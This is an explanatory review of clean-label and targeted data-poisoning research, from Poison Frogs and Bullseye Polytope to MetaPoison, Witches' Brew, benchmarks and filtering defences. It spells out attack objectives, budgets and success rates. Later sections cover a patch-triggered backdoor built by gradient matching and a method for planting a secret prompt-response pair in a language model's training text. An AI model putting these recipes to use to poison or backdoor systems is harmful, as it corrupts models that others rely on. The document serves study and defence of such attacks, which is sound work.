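# W. Ronny Huang's data-poisoning papers and their influence on later attacks and data security

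## Clean-label poisoning and the feature-space attacks, from Poison Frogs to Bullseye Polytope

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The crudest version makes the model worse at everything, which its owner discovers at the first accuracy test. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only one or a few chosen inputs and leaves overall accuracy intact, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack.

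Two better-known attacks need access to the input once the model is in use. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the image given to a trained model, usually by amounts too small to see, so that the model misclassifies it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a trigger appears, such as a small pattern in a picture, and must later get that trigger into the input. Neither is much use to an attacker who cannot change the input. For example, guards at a gate can make a visitor take off her hat and sunglasses, and a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails cannot edit those emails. Targeted poisoning still works in such cases because it doesn't require changing the target image (the one the attacker wants the model to misclassify).

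Targeted poisoning is easy if the attacker controls the labels. She adds a copy of the target image to the training set under the wrong label, and a network that fits its training data will give the target that label. But anyone who looks at the copy will notice that its label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps the label a human checker would give it, so the attacker has to make, for example, a picture of a dog, labelled "dog", that causes the network to misclassify a particular fish. The University of Maryland's page *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) gives the example of a company that collects photographs from its staff for a face-recognition system, and an employee who submits a doctored picture that later gives her control over the system.

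W. Ronny Huang worked on these attacks at the University of Maryland. He shared first authorship of *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) with Ali Shafahi, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) with Chen Zhu, and *MetaPoison* (2020) with Jonas Geiping. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists him third of seven authors on Geiping's *Witches' Brew* (2020). Tom Goldstein of Maryland is last author on all four papers. Huang has since changed fields. His Google Research page lists him as a research scientist for speech and language data, and he led the speech-recognition study *Multilingual and Fully Non-Autoregressive ASR with Large Language Model Fusion* (2024) there.

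### Poison Frogs: one picture that collides with the target

Most layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in feature space. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can have almost the same features. The feature collision attack in Poison Frogs exploits this.

Shafahi and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the victim's network and its weights but not the training data. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, since many people build on the same few downloadable networks. The attacker picks a target image t, say a fish, and a base image b from the class she wants the fish to end up in, say a dog. She then looks for the picture x that minimises

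||f(x) − f(t)||² + β||x − b||²

where f(x) is the picture's features. The first term is small when x sits near the fish in feature space. The second is small when x still looks like the dog, and β sets the trade-off between the two.

The search starts from the dog picture and alternates two moves. The first is an ordinary gradient step that shrinks only the first term and yields an intermediate picture x̂. The second mixes the dog back in by replacing x̂ with (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ), a weighted average of x̂ and b, where λ is the step size. In the main experiment the search ran for at most 1,000 rounds and stopped early once the poison's features came within 3 units of the target's. The threshold was 3 because that was the smallest distance between any two pictures in the training set.

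The victim then trains on data that include this picture, which has the features of a fish but is labeled a dog. If the victim uses transfer learning and retrains only the last layer, the features cannot change, so the model can classify the poison as a dog only by moving the boundary. Training rotates the boundary until the poison falls on the dog side. The target fish ends up on that side too, because its features are close to the poison's and it is not in the training set, so training does not correct the error. Shafahi and colleagues measured an average rotation of 23 degrees, most of it in the first pass through the data.

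Their test used InceptionV3, a pretrained image network, with 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet. They targeted each of the 1,099 test images in turn, using a single poison each time, and every attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other images, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had reached a 57% success rate on the same task in 2017 with a different method. Shafahi and colleagues still had a 100% success rate when they allowed no pixel to change by more than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. They also succeeded on all 100 targets in a test that added cats as a third class.

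Poison Frogs attributes its perfect score in 1,099 trials to the victim network having more trainable weights (2,048 in the last layer) than training pictures (1,801, counting the poison). Because no pictures were duplicated, some setting of those weights fits every example exactly, however odd one of them is, so the network was certain to memorise the poison. With many more training pictures than weights, it might have misclassified the poisoned dog picture, and Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning.

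When all the layers are fine-tuned, the attacker loses the other advantage, fixed features. The team tested this with a small version of AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They added one poisoned frog picture to the training data to make the network classify a particular airplane as a frog. This time the boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of the frogs, while the target's stayed among those of the airplanes. In hindsight, one should expect this, because the poison depends on a flaw in how the early layers process pictures, and training on the poison with its correct label repairs that flaw.

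To get round this, the team used 50 poisons made from 50 different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at 30% opacity, before running the usual search. The overlay gives every poison some visual content in common with the target, which retraining cannot easily remove. The variety of base images makes it hard for the network to find features that separate all of the poisons from the target at once. The boundary again moved by no more than fractions of a degree, but retraining now dragged the target's features into the base class along with the poisons. With dogs as bases, about 60% of attacks on 30 random bird targets succeeded. Attacks succeeded on 70% of airplanes that were already hard for the network to classify, against 53% of random ones. When the team left out any one of the three ingredients (the search, the variety or the overlay), the attack stopped working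 reliably.

The 60% success rate required only 50 poison images, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10, but the network started from pretrained weights and trained for just ten more passes at a very low learning rate. This is very different from training from scratch. The overlay also makes the clean-label description less convincing. Shafahi and colleagues say that it goes unnoticed at 30% opacity for *some* targets, and they concede that the airplane-and-frog poisons look more altered than the bird-and-dog ones. Two years later, Huang and colleagues themselves called the overlay critical to the earlier results and noted that feature collision fails when the victim trains from scratch.

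### Convex Polytope: surrounding the target

Feature collision also needs the victim's exact network. A different network has a different feature space, and a dog that coincides with the fish in one may be far from it in another. Zhu and colleagues tried making the poison collide with the target in several surrogate models, which the attacker trains to stand in for the unknown network, but found this inadequate. Each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of numbers that the poison has to match, and the search tends to match them by making the target visible in the poison. In one of their examples, photographs of hooks meant to make the network misclassify a fish acquired a visible tail, and in one case nearly the whole fish.

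Their way out was to stop asking for a collision. Suppose the attacker has k poisons, all from the same class. The convex hull of their features is the region they enclose: the segment between two points, the triangle between three, and a polytope in general. A point lies in it exactly when it is a weighted average of the poisons, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues proved that the following two statements are equivalent:

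- The target's features lie in the convex hull of the poisons' features.
- Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label gives the target that label too.

A linear classifier assigns each label to a region bounded by flat surfaces. Such a region is convex, so if it contains all the poisons, it also contains any target inside their convex hull. If the target lies outside the hull, some flat surface separates it from all the poisons, and the victim's classifier could label every poison correctly and still get the target right. The poisons can be quite far from the target, as long as they surround it.

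The attack, Convex Polytope, therefore minimises the distance from the target to the nearest weighted average of the poisons, summed over the surrogates:

Σᵢ ||fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)||² / ||fᵢ(t)||²

Here fᵢ gives the features in surrogate i, pⱼ is the j-th poison, and the coefficient cᵢⱼ is that poison's weight, which may differ between surrogates. The division stops surrogates with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each round of the search finds the best coefficients for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the poisons, and clips any pixel that differs by more than ε from its value in the base image. The attacker also leaves on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so that every round uses slightly different surrogates without using more memory.

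The main test used 18 surrogates, three each of six architectures. The victims were pretrained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and then had their last layer retrained on 500 others, 50 per class. Five of those 500 were poisoned ship images, meant to make the victim classify a particular frog as a ship. The "1%" in the paper's abstract is therefore a share of the small fine-tuning set, and the pretraining data was untouched. The abstract also gives success rates of over 50%, while the body of the paper gives rates above or close to 50% against most of the eight victim networks, two of which had architectures that no surrogate shared. Feature collision, given the same surrogates, never passed 50% against any victim.

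Two conditions helped the attacker. Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made the victim overfit its 500 images. The theorem applies only if the victim labels the poisons as intended, which is much less likely without overfitting. They also set ε at 0.1, which is about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. The dog-and-fish attack had succeeded with 2 steps.

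When the victim fine-tuned all its layers, poisons built on last-layer features almost never worked, and they never worked against ResNet50, even though it was one of the surrogate architectures. Cutting each surrogate into blocks and surrounding the target with poisons at several depths at once raised success above 60% against every victim whose architecture appeared among the surrogates. GoogLeNet, which is built rather differently and had no surrogate in this test, remained very hard to poison.

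### Bullseye Polytope: putting the target in the middle

The Convex Polytope loss falls to zero as soon as the target is inside the hull, no matter how far inside. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara (2020) pointed out that the search therefore tends to leave the target just within the edge, where a small difference between the surrogates' feature space and the victim's is enough to push it out. They fixed this by simplifying the algorithm, removing a step so that every coefficient was set to 1/k and minimising the distance from the target to the average of the poisons.

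Two poisons on a line are enough to show the difference. If the target's feature is at 0, poisons at −0.1 and 2 enclose it. Weights of about 0.95 and 0.05 make their average exactly 0, so the Convex Polytope loss is zero and the search has nothing left to improve. Poisons at −1 and 1 also enclose the target with zero loss. If the victim's network leaves the poisons in place but puts the target at −0.2, the target is no longer between −0.1 and 2, and a boundary at −0.15 would label both poisons "ship" and the target "frog". The target is still between −1 and 1. With equal weights, the problem can be detected before the victim trains, because −0.1 and 2 average 0.95, while −1 and 1 average 0.

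Feature collision gives the wrong result in this example. It sums each poison's squared distance from the target, so the pair at −1 and 1 gets a penalty of 2, although that pair works. Two poisons both at 0.1 would get a penalty of only 0.02 without enclosing the target.

Zhu and colleagues had already come close to the Santa Barbara idea. Setting every coefficient in their objective to 1/k in effect gives Bullseye Polytope, though they described this special case as feature collision. With equal coefficients, the loss depends on the *average* of the poisons, which can sit on the target while no single poison is near it.

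Bullseye Polytope outperformed Convex Polytope, and by most where Convex Polytope was weakest. The gain averaged 7.44 percentage points with only the last layer retrained, and 26.75 points, averaged over eight victim networks, with all layers fine-tuned. Both figures belong to a version that centres the target and also averages the features over three random dropout draws in each round. Without the extra draws, the gain with all layers fine-tuned was 18.25 points. Aghakhani and colleagues report that extra draws did not help Convex Polytope, so the comparison seems fair, but the 26.75-point gain reflects both improvements.

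Bullseye Polytope also checked that centring mattered, not just fixing the coefficients. It tested nine sets of fixed but unequal coefficients, and the sets closer to equal generally did better, especially against architectures that no surrogate model shared.

The speed-up may have mattered just as much to other researchers. Convex Polytope needed 17 GPU-hours to make five poisons for one target, and about 15 of those went to finding the coefficients. When all layers were fine-tuned, the three-draw version of Bullseye Polytope took 98 minutes, 12 times faster than Convex Polytope's 1,180 minutes, and the plain version took 15 minutes. Testing a defence requires poisons for many targets, and few people will make them if each target takes 17 hours.

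Aghakhani and colleagues then addressed a practical weakness of all the earlier attacks, which target a single image file. Someone who wants a system to misclassify her car does not know what angle the camera will photograph it from. So they replaced the target's features with the average over several photographs of the same object. They used pictures of cars on a turntable, with "frog" as the false label. When the victim retrained only the last layer of its model, using five photographs instead of one raised the success rate on angles the attacker had not used by more than 16 percentage points, to 49.56%. When the victim fine-tuned the whole model, the gain was 12 points. The number of poisons stayed at five.

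Other results in the same paper are less encouraging for an attacker. In the tests described so far, she could train her surrogates on the same images as the victim's network. With no images in common, the success rates of Bullseye Polytope and Convex Polytope both dropped to between 20% and 25%, with hardly any difference between them, even though only the last layer was retrained. The frog-to-ship pairing that both teams used was also slightly easier to attack than average, with a success rate of 47.25%, compared with 40.83% over all 90 pairs of classes.

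The size of the changes also affects the success rate. In shorter runs of 800 rounds, five poisons succeeded 42.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, 33% at 0.03 (about 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale), and 4.5% at 0.01. Ten poisons raised the rate at ε = 0.1 to 57.75%, but the attacker has to get them into a fine-tuning set of only 500 pictures.

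## How MetaPoison and Witches' Brew poison networks trained from scratch

The feature-space attacks rely on the features of an existing network. A victim who trains from scratch starts from random weights, so the attacker has no finished feature space to target. The poisons will also help shape the features the network learns, so the attacker has to plan for the training process.

Her task then has two levels. She looks for the poisons Xₚ that minimise

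L_adv(xₜ, y_adv; θ*(Xₚ)), where θ*(Xₚ) = argmin over θ of L_train(X_c ∪ Xₚ, Y; θ)

The second expression describes the victim's training, which finds the weights θ that best fit the clean images X_c and the poisons Xₚ to their correct labels Y. In the first, the attacker minimizes her loss L_adv, which is low when the trained network gives the target xₜ the wrong label y_adv. She controls only the poisons, and each must stay close to its base image.

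To improve a poison image by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how changing one of the image's pixels would change the victim's final weights. In Huang and colleagues' setting, those weights result from about 100,000 small updates, each of which depends on the one before, and an exact answer requires differentiating through all of them. Researchers had done this for simple models such as linear classifiers. Luis Muñoz-González and colleagues tried a version of it on deep networks in 2017, failed, and concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms. More computing power might not have helped much, because numerical errors grow with every step and the exact answer holds only for one set of random starting weights and one ordering of the images, neither of which the attacker knows.

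### MetaPoison: looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison replaces the 100,000 steps with two. The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate with weights θ₀ and trains it for two steps on data that include the current poisons:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀)
θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁)

Here α is the step size. The attacker computes her own loss at θ₂, works back through the two steps to find how each poison pixel affected that loss, and changes the pixels to lower it. The technique comes from meta-learning, in which researchers improve a training procedure by differentiating through a few of its steps.

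Poisons made with a single surrogate overfit to that network at that stage of its training. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates, each trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) longer than the last, and averaged the attacker's loss over all of them. After each update to the poisons, every surrogate trained for another epoch on clean data, and any that reached the end of the range restarted from new random weights. The poisons took 60 updates to make, and making 500 of them for CIFAR-10 took about 6 GPU-hours. Each pixel could change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, apart from a slight additional shift in the picture's colours.

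Looking more than two steps ahead should in theory approximate the real problem better, but it lowered MetaPoison's success rate. A NeurIPS reviewer called this counter-intuitive and asked whether the gains came from solving the two-level problem or just from using many surrogates. The published paper argues that a rough solution that works on unseen networks is more useful than an exact one for a single network, and that a short look ahead prevents overfitting. This is plausible, but it supports much of the reviewer's point. The two-level problem motivates MetaPoison, but the attack's success seems to depend at least as much on the variety of surrogates as on the accuracy of the solution.

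Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on CIFAR-10, using poisoned dog images to attack bird targets and poisoned frog images to attack airplane targets. For each pairing, they attacked ten targets and trained six victim networks per target from scratch. With a poison budget of 1% of the training set, or 500 images, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across three architectures. Feature collision, which they tried on the dog-and-bird pairing, had a 0% success rate at every budget. MetaPoison's success rate fell most steeply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, though a single poisoned dog image occasionally fooled a ResNet20.

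MetaPoison also beat feature collision in the setting that method was designed for, where the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network. About 25 poisons reached 100% success without any overlay of the target, whereas Shafahi and colleagues had needed 50 poisons and the overlay to reach about 60%. The MetaPoison images were not close to the target in feature space, so a defence that looks for such collisions may miss them.

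Poisons transferred unevenly between architectures. Those made on ResNet20 succeeded 72% of the time against ConvNetBN, a six-layer network, and 85% against VGG13. Those made on VGG13 succeeded only 26% of the time against ResNet20 and 49% against VGG13 itself, so an attacker targeting VGG13 would have done better to use ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that VGG13 makes a poor surrogate because it lacks batch normalisation, a rescaling of activations during training that may keep the poisons from overfitting. Success also depended on the victim's training settings, falling from a baseline of 95% to 76% when the victim used data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images.

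A harder test used Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on uploaded images and hides the architecture and settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images they had poisoned using ResNet20, and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. Success rates exceeded 15% at poison budgets as low as 0.5%, or 250 images. With 20 models, each success adds five percentage points, so this result rests on a handful of cases. It still shows that the attack can work when the attacker knows almost nothing about the system. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that a customer could train several models and take a majority vote. This should defeat an attack that fools fewer than half of them, but it would require several times as much training.

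The attacker chooses her own loss function, so she can also pursue goals that feature collision does not allow. For example, she might submit altered photographs of herself so that a face-recognition system later fails to recognise her. In a CIFAR-10 version of this attack, poisoned bird images made the network misclassify a target bird in every trial, and poisoned airplane images did the same for a target airplane in 95% of trials. But the attacker could poison 10% of the training set, and each class makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10, so she had altered every bird or airplane image in it.

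### Witches' Brew: imitating one gradient

Each MetaPoison update involves the whole training set and 24 networks, so the attack takes a lot of computation. It also assumes that the attacker has the victim's data, which one reviewer thought unrealistic. Witches' Brew requires only one trained network and the images that the attacker will poison.

Witches' Brew starts from a crude attack that puts the target into the training set under the wrong label. For that example, the victim computes the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that would increase the error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The picture influences the network only through this gradient. If correctly labelled pictures produced the same gradient, the network would learn the same mistake from them.

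Let g_adv be the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and g_poison the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce with their correct labels. The attack minimises

B = 1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (||g_adv|| ||g_poison||)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because gradient length varies enormously over training. When they also matched length, the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 91% to 61%.

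In a network with two weights, the mislabelled target might produce the gradient (3, 4) and the poisons (4, 3). Both gradients have length 5 and their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If the victim takes a gradient descent step on the poisons with a learning rate of 0.01, the weights change by (−0.04, −0.03) and the attacker's loss falls by about 0.24. The same step on the mislabelled target would lower it by about 0.25. A poison gradient of (4, −3), at right angles to the target's, would leave it roughly unchanged.

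The attacker takes a network trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed. She picks images from the class she wants the target to end up in, adds random changes within the perturbation bound, and adjusts those changes 250 times to lower B. She does this from eight random starts and keeps the best set. At every adjustment she shifts, crops and flips the poisons at random, as a victim might. On CIFAR-10, poisons made without this augmentation always worked against victims who did not augment their data, but only 32.5% of the time against those who did. Including the augmentation when making the poisons raised that 32.5% to 91.25%.

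### Does the alignment last?

The attack aligns the gradients at one set of weights, but the victim's weights change thousands of times during training. Geiping and colleagues address this with a convergence argument. If the victim's steps are small enough, and the gradient of the victim's whole training loss has a positive cosine with the gradient of the attacker's loss, each step lowers the attacker's loss. If the cosine also stays above a fixed positive number from some point onwards, the attacker's gradient shrinks to zero, meaning that her loss levels off.

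The theorem's limit on the step size depends on the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, but the theorem states this ratio upside down. Its proof correctly puts the attacker's gradient on top, because a long training gradient produces a long step that can overshoot. The corrected limit gets tighter as the attack succeeds and the attacker's gradient shrinks. The theorem also sets no minimum step size, so a victim whose steps shrink quickly enough could meet all its conditions and stop before the attacker's loss levels off. Even if the loss does level off, it can still be too high for the target to change its label.

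The bigger problem is the assumption that alignment lasts, which Geiping and colleagues call their strongest assumption. They expect alignment to carry over because an attacker who could change the poison without limit would turn it into the target image, which would match at any weights. That case is far from the actual attack, which can change each pixel by at most 8 or 16.

*Witches' Brew* measured the average cosine between the attacker's gradient and the training gradient. In a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, it soon turned negative, which means that ordinary training pushes the target away from the wrong label. In a poisoned ResNet-18, it stayed positive. Fowl (2022), in *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, the dissertation of one of the paper's two first authors, qualifies this to "after a small number of epochs". His plots also show that the alignment is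 weak, with a scale that runs from −0.05 to 0.1 for training as a whole and only up to about 0.01 after the fourteenth epoch. A cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees.

That is far below the 0.96 in the example, as expected, because the 500 poisons are spread over about 390 batches of 128 images. A typical batch contains at most two poisons, so the clean images dominate its gradient. However, forty epochs amount to over 15,000 steps, and a slight push in a consistent direction can add up. The measurements support that explanation but do not confirm the theorem's assumption, because they are averages over whole epochs and the theorem requires a positive cosine at every step. The victim networks that the team trained provide better evidence that the attack works.

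### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget, using ten random targets and eight victims for each. They tested Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope by putting those attacks' objectives into their own procedure, with a single surrogate.

| Attack | Six-layer network, ε = 32 | ResNet-18, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | 86.25% | 90% |
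| MetaPoison | 35% (at ε = 16) | 42.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 52.5% | 1.25% |

On ResNet-18, the feature-space attacks almost never work. On the shallow network, they beat MetaPoison, although at twice its perturbation bound. Feature collision can therefore succeed against training from scratch if the network is shallow and the attacker can make large changes, even though the MetaPoison paper reports a 0% success rate for it.

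MetaPoison itself scores well below most of its own paper's results, and several differences in the set-up probably contribute:

- The victims augmented their data, which had cost MetaPoison 19 percentage points in its own tests.
- The networks were larger, and the attack had to do without its colour shift.
- Huang and colleagues had tuned the settings for ε = 8. At ε = 32 the attack seemed to overfit, which is why the table gives its result at 16 for the small network.
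- The class pairs were random, though this may matter less, since Huang and colleagues had tried every pair and found their usual two representative.

Nobody has separated these effects. The 47.5-point gap on ResNet-18 is too large to be noise, since the standard errors are about 4 and 8 points, but some of it may come from the conditions rather than the method.

Gradient matching's clearer advantage is that it needs far less computation. ImageNet has over a million training images, and Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning it with MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days. Gradient matching took under four GPU-hours, at least 3,000 times less. They concede that clever caching could reduce the MetaPoison figure, but hardly by a factor of thousands. An attacker using gradient matching can also download a trained ImageNet model instead of training one.

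With a budget of 0.05% of the training images and ε = 8, Witches' Brew succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet, or on eight of ten targets with one victim network each. This was the first targeted poisoning of a modern network trained from scratch on the full dataset. All the poisons come from one class, and each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes holds about 0.1% of the data, so an attacker with a 0.05% budget has to alter about half of the images in that class. At 0.1%, the budget in several of the other ImageNet tests, the attacker alters nearly all of them.

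The attacker doesn't need the victim to collect every poison. In a small test, all five attacks succeeded when the team randomly discarded half of the victim's training data, poisons included, and three of five succeeded when it discarded 70%. Adding targets lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poison budget, from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four.

The attack on Google Cloud AutoML was weaker. The team uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet and tried to make the service classify one picture of an otter as a Labrador. They used a 0.1% budget and raised ε to 32, four times the bound used for the 80% result. "Labrador" was among the model's top five answers in all five runs but came first in only one, a 20% success rate by the usual standard.

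### What later attacks took from gradient matching

With this method, the attacker's gradient can come from many pictures instead of one. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) uses this to build a backdoor. It averages the gradient over many images from one class, each with a small colourful patch and the wrong label, and makes poisons whose gradient matches that average. The poisons do not contain the patch, so someone inspecting the training data cannot find the trigger there. The patch works on new images of that class, not just one target, but, as with any backdoor, the attacker has to get it into the input.

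Keeping one clean-trained network fixed as the surrogate limited the attack here. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget, Souri and colleagues got only 34% success that way. Periodically retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data raised this to 59%, choosing the images with the largest gradients as poisons raised it to 63%, and doing both raised it to 85%. On ImageNet with a 0.05% budget, retraining raised success from 22% to 44%. This fits the weak spot in the convergence argument, which is that poisons tuned to a network that wasn't trained on them are a poor match for one that is. Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 still succeeded only about 30% of the time against other architectures.

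When several parties train a model together, a malicious one can ruin it by sending an arbitrary gradient. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked whether someone who can submit only training images could do the same. They searched for images whose gradients resemble the malicious ones, which no real picture had produced. This is harder than the task in Witches' Brew, where the gradient to be matched comes from an actual image. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has weights, so there may be no picture that produces the desired gradient.

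With 1% of each batch poisoned, the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues made three of four training runs collapse when the victim used plain gradient descent. Against Adam, a common training method that rescales each step, the attack slowed training but did not ruin the model. The attacker also knew the current weights and submitted new poisons at every step, a setup that Bouaziz and colleagues call impractical for now.

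The same group has also used targeted poisoning for a more benign purpose, detecting whether a model has trained on someone's data. Huang and colleagues had suggested that a copyright owner could poison her own images and later check for this by querying a model with the secret target. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to text. It uses gradient-based optimisation to make training text that teaches a language model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the text. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens (the word fragments that such models read) was enough for models pre-trained from scratch, and it did not reduce their performance on standard benchmarks. The owner could then detect the use of her data with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵, so a chance match is practically impossible.

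## How the attacks fared in common benchmarks and against defences

Each team chose its own test conditions, so the success rates are hard to compare. For example, Zhu and colleagues limited how much Convex Polytope could change each pixel, but compared it with a version of feature collision that had no such limit. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) retested the attacks under one protocol in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* They too worked at Maryland, and Goldstein is again the last author.

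"Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?" stated in the abstract of its 2020 preprint that existing methods "fail in realistic settings", but in the published abstract stated only that they "may not generalize to realistic settings". The softer wording fits the results better, because one attack improved under a more realistic condition and Witches' Brew, which came out after the preprint, works against networks trained from scratch.

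### What had flattered the attacks

The team first reproduced each attack in roughly its original set-up, but with random targets and 100 trials. They then changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Data augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Data augmentation, plain gradient descent with momentum (SGD) | 51% | 12% |
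| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining on different images (CIFAR-100) | 16% | 100% |
| Victim with an unknown architecture | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

Every change except the switch to SGD made feature collision less effective. Replacing its original victim, a small AlexNet, with a ResNet-18 cut its success rate to 4%. Convex Polytope remained effective under a tighter perturbation bound and did even better when the pretraining and fine-tuning images came from different datasets, as they usually do in practice. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Their figures support this for Convex Polytope but not for feature collision, which did slightly better with SGD.

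They also fairly criticised the habit of testing a single pair of classes, but in their own test the original pairs did not make the attacks look more effective. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time with its usual airplane targets and frog poisons, and 92% with random pairs. For Convex Polytope, the rates were 83% and 88%. Knowing the exact target picture helped the attacker far more than the choice of classes did, as the results with flipped images show.

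Dataset size affects an attack's success rate even when the poison budget stays at 1%. Convex Polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 images, the size Zhu and colleagues had used, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%. Attacks with the same percentage budget are therefore comparable only if the datasets are also the same size.

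### The benchmark scores

The benchmark fixes the targets and base images in advance, sets the perturbation bound at 8 and requires every victim to use data augmentation. For transfer learning, the victim freezes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker has a ResNet-18, which is also the white-box victim model. The black-box victim models are a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. For training from scratch, the attacker poisons 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the score is averaged over all three architectures.

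| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% |

MetaPoison has no score in these tests. Among the attacks that do, Bullseye Polytope is far ahead when the attacker knows the network, but its lead nearly disappears when the attacker doesn't. The tests used one surrogate network, whereas Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope originally relied on many. The ranking also changes with the number of poisons. With 100 poisons instead of 25, feature collision reached 59% in the white-box test and Convex Polytope only 38%, so surrounding the target isn't always better than colliding with it.

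Witches' Brew succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, according to the benchmark website of Schwarzschild and colleagues. In the Witches' Brew paper, Geiping and colleagues report a higher average across the three networks, 29.67%, because their figure for MobileNetV2 is 36%. They increased the average to 40.67% by making the poisons on six surrogate models, two of each architecture, which raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%. The 45% on ResNet-18 is half of what they had reported in their own CIFAR-10 test, where each pixel could change by twice as much.

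On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, Bullseye Polytope had the highest success rate in the from-scratch test, at 44%, 12 points above Witches' Brew. This is surprising for an attack designed for transfer learning, but the test had only 25 trials, so the lead amounts to three successes. Schwarzschild and colleagues report standard errors of more than 9 points for both scores, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

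The benchmark's conditions may still be easier for an attacker than those in practice. When the team searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Someone who controlled 10% of one ImageNet class would hold 0.01% of the dataset, a fifth of the poisoning budget with which Witches' Brew reached 80%.

Average success rates over random targets also obscure how widely results vary between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran gradient matching on 100 airplane pictures with each of the nine possible wrong labels, eight times per combination. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack worked every time for 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%. Pictures that clean networks classified correctly throughout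 training were harder to poison. A defender can measure how consistently clean networks classify each picture correctly, without running an attack, and give the vulnerable pictures extra protection.

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets. This makes sense when the attacker has one fixed target, such as her own face. If any of a thousand pictures would serve her purpose, she will pick an easy one, and even the average across targets will understate the danger.

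### Filtering out the poisons

Huang was also a joint first author of *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a filter against feature-space attacks. Such an attack might place a poisoned dog picture near a target fish in feature space, where most of its neighbours are fish. The filter finds the k nearest neighbours of every training image and removes the image if its label is not the most common one among them. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons cannot form a majority. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images in a class.

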